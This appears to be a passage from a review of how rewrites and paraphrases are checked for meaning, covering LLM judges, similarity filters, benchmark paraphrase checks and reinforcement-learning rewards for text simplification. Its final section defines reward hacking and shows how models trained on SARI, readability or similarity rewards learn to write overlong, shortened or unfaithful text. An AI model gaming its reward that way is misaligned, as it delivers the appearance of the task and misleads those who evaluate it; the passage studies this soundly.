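Other evidence shows that judges can be too strict. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rate the fidelity of paraphrases from 0 to 1 and GPT-5-mini to check its verdicts. GPT-5-mini rejected only 1 to 2% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. Nearly all the disagreements were over paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini rejected and GPT-5-mini accepted. The rate of these false negatives was 8 to 9% on one set of texts and 36 to 52% on a set with contradictory content. GPT-5-mini is not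 a human standard, and it may have been too lenient. Still, filtering with one model instead of the other will keep a very different set of paraphrases.

### Paraphrases that read like riddles

Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) found in *SPARTA* that LLM judges were too lenient. They looked for paraphrased requests that would make models fail to mark the right object in a picture, and the judges accepted some confusing or inaccurate paraphrases as valid. One replaced "the youngest person" with a description of whoever would stand nearest the start of a line in order of birth, which, taken literally, is the oldest person. Another described "the sauce" as a somewhat fluid component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish.

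The researchers labelled 310 pairs by hand and compared the labels with the judgments of two LLMs. Precision is the share of paraphrases approved by an LLM that were valid, and recall is the share of valid paraphrases that the LLM approved.

| Set-up | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, simple yes/no question | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-32B, detailed instructions and ten examples | 0.53 | 0.95 |
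| The same, plus two filters | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, simple question | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| The same, plus two filters | 0.80 | 0.60 |

These figures imply that about 111 of the 310 paraphrases were valid. With the simple question, Qwen3-32B approved roughly 116 of the 199 invalid ones, or 58%. Detailed instructions lowered this to about 47%, and adding the filters lowered it to about 23%. The same model clearly separated good from bad explanations in *BIOME-Bench*, where the errors were central to the content and the judge scored each text on four named qualities.

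Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as valid. They required a paraphrase to keep the original's capital letters and final punctuation, because their requests could be fragments or full sentences. Some of Qwen's "errors" were therefore only missed full stops, and one of the two filters was a simple rule that checked for these.

The other filter rejected any paraphrase whose embedding had a cosine similarity below 0.825 with the original. Cosine similarity is a poor test of meaning by itself, but it can complement a judge because its errors are different. For example, a short request rewritten as a riddle has a low cosine because the wording is so different, even if the judge accepts it. The filter doesn't catch a single changed word that alters the meaning, and it can discard faithful paraphrases that use new words.

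### Separate criteria, nearly the same score

An LLM judge asked to score several qualities separately may not judge them separately. In the experts' ratings for *DETECT*, simplicity and meaning preservation correlated at only 0.25, while in the LLM judges' scores they correlated at 0.82. The LLM judges' scores for simplicity and fluency correlated at 0.94. They apparently based all three scores on one general impression of each rewrite.

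This explains why the judges did so badly on simplicity. The experts' ratings of meaning had a correlation of 0.25 with their ratings of simplicity, and the judges' simplicity scores did only slightly better, at 0.28. The judges' scores therefore contained little information about simplicity beyond what a good score of meaning would provide.

The experts also disagreed more about simplicity (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, compared with 0.78 for meaning), which limits how closely any metric can match their ratings. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.64, so a perfect metric could still reach a correlation of about 0.80, compared with 0.42 for BERTScore. The judges were small models, and larger ones might be better at telling the qualities apart.

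Overlap between criteria also undermines the rule that a very low score on one criterion determines the total. The rule works only if the judge gives a fluent but false rewrite a low score for meaning. If the judge gives it 70 for meaning, 80 for simplicity and 90 for fluency, the total is 78.

*German4All* (2025) is a collection of German paraphrases at different reading levels. People evaluated a small part of it, and an LLM judge answered the same questions about all 131,365 pairs. Several of the judge's answers correlated significantly with the human annotations, including those on added information and complexity. But it was stricter than people about information lost in the simplest versions, so such a judge would favour versions that are too hard for the readers who need the simplest ones.

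### Training a metric on a judge's scores

*DETECT* also used its judges' scores as training data. It had six models simplify 100 sentences and trained a small neural network to predict the judges' three scores for each result. A judge's scores cost far less than expert ratings. LENS, by comparison, needed 12,000 human ratings.

| Correlation of the trained metric with | Meaning preservation | Simplicity | Fluency |
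|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM judges | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| The experts | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The method is useful for scoring meaning, where the metric agrees with the experts better than BERTScore does (0.68 against 0.48), although it was trained without expert ratings. On simplicity, its scores match the judges' closely but the experts' poorly.

When a metric is trained on a judge's ratings, the judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, and the metric can become more accurate than the judge. But if the judge consistently overrates fluent rewrites that lose the meaning, the metric learns to overrate them too, and more training data of the same kind would not help much. *DETECT* had this problem, since it did not give low scores to most of the rewrites that experts rated low. Its low scores were more trustworthy, because experts gave good ratings to few of the rewrites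 that received them.

The table also shows why a metric needs to be tested against human ratings. If it were compared only with the judges, its correlations would be about 0.8 on all three qualities.

### Length and the position of the error

A judge's overall score for a long text can be high despite a serious error, as can an average entailment score. Aksoy and colleagues embedded an altered sentence in Wikipedia passages of up to 19 sentences. The average score rose with passage length for every model, since one wrong sentence makes up a smaller part of a longer text. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, a filter that required a score of at least 90 would have accepted 99% of the pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, but only 16% with GPT-4o.

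Aksoy and colleagues do not say which scores are right, and they asked the models about similarity. A passage with one reversed sentence out of 19 is very similar to its original, but it is not a faithful rewrite. To check faithfulness, asking for each change in meaning therefore makes more sense than asking for one overall similarity score.

The position of the error mattered less for most models. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 took off up to 5 or 6 points more for an error in the first half of a text than for one in the second half. The difference was about one point or less for the other five.

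The wording of the rubric had larger effects. When the researchers removed the descriptions of the score levels, the average score Gemma gave texts with a negated sentence rose from 81 to 91. With a rubric that stressed equivalence instead of shared topics, the average fell to 64. Even with this rubric, Gemma placed 75% of the texts with "and" and "or" swapped in the top level, which is meant for completely equivalent texts.

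They also tried to make the judgment more objective by having Gemma list the facts in each text and a program compare the two lists. Identical texts scored only 58 out of 100 on average, because Gemma worded the same facts differently each time. Splitting a text into facts can therefore add more noise than it removes, unless the comparison allows for different wording.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

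People often use models from the same company both to write and to judge, so a judge's preference for its own style would bias the result. Newer evidence suggests that models share a preference for LLM-written text in general, and that any preference for their own text is small or depends on the task.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five LLMs chose between a person's and a model's description of a product, scientific paper or film. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how attractive each writer's text was and how much each judge liked model text (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the task was to choose the more attractive text, not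 the more faithful one.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) used a program to check whether revisions followed their instructions. According to Żatuchin, it found no self-preference in four families of mid-sized models, but could not rule out effects below 13 points. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that judges, except Claude Sonnet, scored their own family's text higher overall. It also found that changing the author's name on the same text changed its score, and that texts labelled as LLM-written scored lower than texts with a human name.

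Self-preference cannot explain Kaliutau's main result. Gemma wrote all the rewrites, but DeepSeek was the judge with the largest increase in false approvals. The prompts also did not say who had written the candidates. A shared preference for LLM prose might contribute, which could be tested by having people reword the text around the altered sentences.

### Repeated calls and reworded prompts

A judge may give different verdicts on the same rewrite from one run to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studied this on 29 tasks in which judges chose the better of two responses. On average, a majority vote needed 11 calls to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 calls. The judges in *DETECT* also sometimes gave different scores to identical inputs.

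A majority vote over repeated calls to a judge reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent error, so the verdict can look more certain without being more accurate. If a judge approves an unfaithful rewrite in 70% of calls, a majority vote over 11 independent calls will approve it 92% of the time.

A judge that gives the same verdict on repeated calls can still change it when the question is reworded. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) treats these as two kinds of stability and reports that a judge can gain one while losing the other. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured stability under rewording with 880 items and 25 judges, using each judge's agreement with itself on repeated calls as the baseline. Rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others. This suggests that verdicts on a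 graded scale need the most care.

The order in which a judge sees two rewrites affects which one it chooses. In the runs that Żatuchin examined, judges chose the first text 11 to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the material. In the typical run, position rather than content decided about 40% of the items. Showing each pair in both orders, as Belem and colleagues did when they compared certainty, reveals such cases.

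### Agreement with which people?

How well a judge's scores correlate with human ratings also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan compared scores from Qwen2.5 32B with separate ratings by three experts and five crowd workers on 1,600 summaries of news articles. On consistency with the article, the quality closest to meaning preservation, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.605 with the experts' average ratings and 0.025 with the crowd workers'. Averaged over four qualities, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.04. Agreement with the crowd workers stayed near zero for models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

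The crowd workers were not answering at random, since one worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the experts and the crowd seem to have measured different things. The experts, unlike the crowd workers, also saw each other's first ratings before giving their final ones. Narayanan does not claim that either group is right. For rewrites, this means the 0.77 in *DETECT*, which measures agreement with three experts, might not hold for the readers who need the simplified text.

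The judge's scores also varied with summary length, but length explained little of the difference in scores between the systems that wrote the summaries. After Narayanan removed the effect of length, differences between systems still accounted for 36.9% of the variation in the judge's scores, down from 39.5%.

Averaging several judges, as the jury of seven models did for simplicity, helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, combined the scores of 11 to 20 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. For simplifications from ASSET, the plain average missed the human ratings by 33.7 points on a 100-point scale. Estimating the influences the judges shared, and trying to separate true quality from shared biases, lowered the error to 27.6 points. This method assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence, so it fails if a bias, such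 as a preference for fluent text, is stronger. Even if the combined scores ranked the rewrites correctly, an error of 28 points would make a fixed pass mark, such as 80 out of 100, unreliable.

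## What happens when a score decides which rewrites are kept or how a model is trained?

A metric that occasionally gives a bad rewrite a high score does little harm when a researcher only wants to compare two systems. It does more harm when the score decides which rewrites are kept, because a filter treats every rewrite above a threshold as equivalent to its original, and the errors that the metric misses stay in the collection. Training a model to raise the score does even more harm, because the model learns to write the kind of text that the metric scores too highly.

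### What gets through a filter

Suppose a model writes 1,000 rewrites, and an automatic check approves 95% of the faithful ones and 30% of the unfaithful ones. The table shows which rewrites remain after the check if 5% or 20% of the original 1,000 are unfaithful.

| | 5% unfaithful | 20% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful rewrites before the check | 50 | 200 |
| Unfaithful rewrites approved | 15 | 60 |
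| Faithful rewrites approved | about 903 | 760 |
| Unfaithful share of the approved rewrites | 1.6% | 7.3% |

In both cases the check cuts the ratio of unfaithful to faithful rewrites to about a third of what it was (0.30/0.95), so the result depends heavily on how many of the rewrites were faithful to begin with. The pass rate is a poor guide to how many errors remain. It is 92% in the first case and 82% in the second, although four times as many errors remain in the second.

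Real checks can be much worse. In Kaliutau's test, one judge approved 79% of the reworded passages that had a planted change of meaning. If such a judge also approved 95% of faithful rewrites, using it to filter a collection with 20% unfaithful rewrites would only lower that share to 17%.

A similarity filter tends to discard unfaithful rewrites that use new words and keep those like the unfaithful stroke sentence, so the errors that survive are the ones the metric is worst at finding. Running the same filter again would remove nothing more.

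### Similarity limits that were too loose

Researchers ran into this problem early in work on *adversarial examples*, which are texts altered so that a classifier changes its verdict although the meaning stays the same. Attack programs replace words with near-synonyms until, for example, a classifier labels a positive film review as negative. They require a minimum cosine similarity to keep the meaning the same.

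Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two such programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier labeled the new version negative, and the program counted that as the classifier's mistake.

The researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They avoided asking about similarity, because people may call two sentences similar if only a few words differ. The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4 ("agree").

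They then used human ratings to choose stricter limits. The new version of TextFooler required a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between swapped words, up from 0.5, and at least 0.98 between whole texts. It also used a grammar checker.

| Texts | Rating, loose limits | Rating, strict limits | Successful attacks, loose limits | Successful attacks, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
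| Film reviews, full length | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |

Most of the classifier's apparent weakness disappeared when strict limits replaced the loose ones. The strict limits probably also excluded some harmless changes, so the true success rate may lie between the two figures.

Loose limits had also distorted a comparison between methods. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both search methods, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often. The errors affected training too. Adding 7,382 examples from the loose version to a classifier's training data lowered its accuracy, while adding 825 from the strict version raised it slightly.

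One remedy is to count the attacks that people accept separately. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports both the usual success rate and the share of attacks that also keep the meaning, according to human annotators. The difference between the two is the share of attacks that pass the automatic limit but, according to the annotators, change the meaning.

### Benchmarks that reword their own questions

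Some recent benchmarks reword existing test questions to see whether a model's performance depends on the wording. If the rewording changes the question, a model that answers the new question correctly will be marked wrong, so these benchmarks need to check that the meaning stays the same.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of well-known benchmarks in many ways, from typos to paraphrases. They report that 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all crucial information, based on GPT-5 finding five failures in 2,400 altered questions. The check covered only typos, deleted common words, merged words and split words. Their criterion was whether the question still had the same correct answer, which is narrower than preserving meaning. For example, a question about which illness a drug prevents has the same answer whether the drug "may" or "will" prevent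 it.

Three experts labelled a smaller sample of 840 altered questions, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94%. If GPT-5 flagged as few questions in this sample as in the larger one, nearly all the disagreements were over questions that the experts, but not GPT-5, judged to have changed in meaning. The true failure rate could then be closer to 6% than to 0.2%. Romanou and colleagues also cite an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between original and altered questions, but in Frias's test an instruction and its reversal also scored 0.96.

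In a separate check, three experts rated GPT-4o's paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o also rated its own paraphrases. Its score matched the experts' rounded average in 83% of cases, but the rank correlation was only 0.447, partly because the ratings varied so little.

Whether such a check is good enough depends on the size of the effect the benchmark reports. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks by 4.6 to 5.7 points, depending on the type of paraphrase, and Claude Opus 4.5's by at most 0.4 points. Flawed paraphrases would hurt both models, so they probably explain little of GPT-5's drop. But Claude Opus 4.5's drop is smaller than the 2% share of ratings below 4, so flawed paraphrases could account for all of it.

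*PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) paraphrases the test data for embedding models. To choose a judge for the paraphrases, Frank and Afli compared similarity ratings from three open LLMs with human ratings for pairs of English texts. They chose Gemma 3 27B, which had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ratings. The three models did worse on longer texts, averaging 0.64 on those of 20 words or more. Gemma then rated how similar paraphrases by the same three models were to the originals.

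| Paraphrasing model | Similarity (0–5) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.26 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.39 | 0.63 |

Frank and Afli also considered edit distance, to avoid near-copies, and speed. They picked Gemma, although it had the lowest similarity score. The embedding models scored an average of 3.9 points lower on the paraphrased English similarity tests. In an initial analysis, the drops were larger with paraphrasing models that changed more words. The researchers take the drops as a sign that embedding models rely on wording. But freer paraphrases may also lose more meaning, in which case a good embedding model should score lower.

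People rated 50 pairs of paraphrases in each of eight languages other than English, and the average rating was 4.05 out of 5. The researchers had required each language to average at least 3.00. Hausa passed with 3.34, although 30% of its pairs fell below 3.00 and 13% got 0, so the requirement let through many bad paraphrases. No one checked the English paraphrases, which Gemma had both written and rated, but three other LLMs gave them similar or higher scores.

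*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a service from IBM Research that offers 68 ways to alter a text. Its LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, decides whether the meaning stayed the same, and edit distance shows whether the text changed enough for that verdict to matter. Tran rejected embedding similarity as the second measure because its correlation with the judge's verdicts was 0.57, so it would add little. The correlation for edit distance was −0.37.

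The judge found the meaning unchanged after 67% of the changes that the catalogue describes as harmless, and after 15% of those meant to alter the content. This shows that it can recognise large changes, but the test used only six input texts. Edit distance also can't show whether the judge is wrong about a heavily changed text. The judge approved one rewrite that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", which can hardly be the same question.

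### Four thousand rewritten abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used a more varied set of checks in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, a study of programs that detect LLM-written text. They had 23 LLM versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the journal *PNAS*. Each model reduced an abstract to bullet points, then expanded these into a new abstract. The researchers discarded only 47 of the 92,000 outputs, all truncated or empty. They measured faithfulness in several ways but did not use it to filter the outputs.

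- *Embedding similarity.* The average cosine between original and rewrite, computed with the MiniLM model, ranged from 0.899 to 0.946 depending on the LLM. Unrelated abstracts averaged 0.109.
- *Numerals.* The average share of the original's numbers that reappeared in the rewrite ranged from 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick to 90.4% for Muse-Glimmer, a recent model from Meta.
- *Capitalised terms.* The average share of names and acronyms that reappeared ranged from 70.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 87.0% for Qwen2.5.

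The figures for numerals overstate how many numbers the rewrites kept, because an abstract without any numbers counts as 100%, and about a third of the abstracts had none. Among the rest, Llama 4 Maverick kept only about 63% of the numbers on average. Some of this loss is harmless, since "0.37" rewritten as "37%" counts as missing. But a filter based on cosine similarity would have passed most of these rewrites.

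Two people also compared 80 rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick with their originals. Both noticed missing details, undefined abbreviations and changed notation. Some rewrites also removed hedges or added content, though only one of the two people noted each of these problems. One rewrite dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase, and another described a laboratory procedure that the original never mentioned. Nakajima and Mizuno did not estimate how often such changes occur.

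Counting numerals and names takes little compute and finds losses that a similarity score misses, so it would make a useful second filter. However, the study's counts detect only what a rewrite dropped. An invented number would pass unless the researcher also checked whether the rewrite's numbers occur in the original. Neither check would flag the unfaithful stroke sentence, which has no numbers or names.

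### When a score becomes the training target

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Filtering rewrites doesn't change the model, but training it on a faulty reward can make it produce a larger share of unfaithful rewrites. In the calculation above, that would mean moving from the first column to the second. A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

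*Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) already combined three scores for this reason. SARI rewards changes to the original, cosine similarity rewards keeping its meaning, and a third term rewards fluency. SARI needs several references to work well, but most collections have only one. With a single reference, it gives credit for accidental matches, so the paper averages it with a version that swaps the roles of output and reference.

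Extra length can also inflate SARI scores. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, found that their model, IberianLLM, often failed to stop writing. The overlong outputs often scored higher on SARI than the same outputs cut short, because extra text has more chances to contain the reference's words.

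The researchers therefore added two penalties. An output identical to the original loses 0.5 from its SARI score, on a scale from 0 to 1, unless the reference is also identical. An output more than five words longer than the reference has its reward multiplied by

exp(−4 × extra words / reference length)

The table shows this reward for the stroke sentences, using Reference A ("The medicine may lower the risk of stroke in some older people") and SARI computed on single words. The third version is the faithful rewrite with a redundant sentence added, "It may lower the risk in some older people."

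| Version | Words | SARI | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 12 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Faithful rewrite | 12 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Faithful rewrite plus a redundant sentence | 21 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Unfaithful rewrite in the editor's words | 12 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The penalties remove the advantage of repetition and reduce the copy's reward to zero, but the unfaithful sentence still earns the highest reward. The length penalty could also discourage useful explanations. With a 12-word reference, a 17-word output loses no reward but an 18-word output loses 86%, so a model would learn not to add six words explaining what a stroke is.

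During training, the share of outputs that triggered the length penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%. SARI on a Catalan translation of the ASSET sentences rose from 47.75 to about 50. On a separate set of expert simplifications, only the model trained on the English data improved significantly, from 43.31 to 44.50. The models were trained to raise this same score, so the gains don't show that readers would find the sentences easier.

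Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues would prefer a reference-free reward and suggest REFeREE for English. Such a reward wouldn't depend on one editor's wording. But Maddela and Alva-Manchego found that REFeREE usually scored texts higher when their longest sentences had been removed, so a model trained on it might learn to delete sentences.

Readability formulas are attractive as rewards because they also need no human reference. In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to rewrite scientific abstracts for the public. When the reward was the Automated Readability Index, which combines word and sentence length, training was very unstable. The outputs often scored as easier to read but still contained many technical terms.

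Wang, Sterman and colleagues got better results by splitting the reward into sentence length and word frequency and giving more weight to word frequency. Too much weight on short sentences made training unstable and the simplifications worse. The final model lowered the reading level by about six US grades, compared with about three for the same kind of model trained only on example pairs. This comparison overstates how much easier the texts became, because the grades and the reward both depend on sentence length and vocabulary. The researchers report that the rewrites stayed accurate, although neither part of the reward measures meaning. A separate penalty kept the model close to its earlier version, which had learned from pairs of abstracts and plainer summaries.

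Rewarding common words can cause problems in medicine, where a rare word may be the name of the drug or disease. *Health Text Simplification* (2024) therefore left word frequency out of its first reward, which used Flesch-Kincaid and cosine similarity to the original. It then paired Flesch-Kincaid with a reward learned from human feedback. *Right at My Level* (2026) bases its vocabulary reward only on the improvement over the original, and adds rewards for coherence and for preserving meaning, measured by entailment. If 6 of 10 content words in the original are at or below the reader's level and 9 of 10 in the rewrite are, the vocabulary reward is 0.3. A model could get the same reward by deleting hard words, so the entailment check has to catch omissions as well as additions.

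Similarity to the original brings back the copy problem. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to write sentences that are hard to translate, shapes its similarity reward so as not to push the model towards near-copies. *RLDE* (2026), a system that edits documents step by step, uses a threshold:

penalty = max(0, limit − cosine similarity)

Above the similarity limit, a closer copy earns nothing extra. A similar penalty applies when an edit shortens the paragraph too much, because deleting text is an easy way to improve a readability score. But as the formulas are written, both penalties compare a paragraph with the version just before the edit, so small losses can add up. If the limit let each edit remove 5% of the words, ten edits could remove 40% without any penalty. Comparing every version with the original paragraph would prevent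 that. *RLDE* also uses human ratings of meaning preservation and coherence, which are not part of the reward, to tell whether the model is really improving the text.
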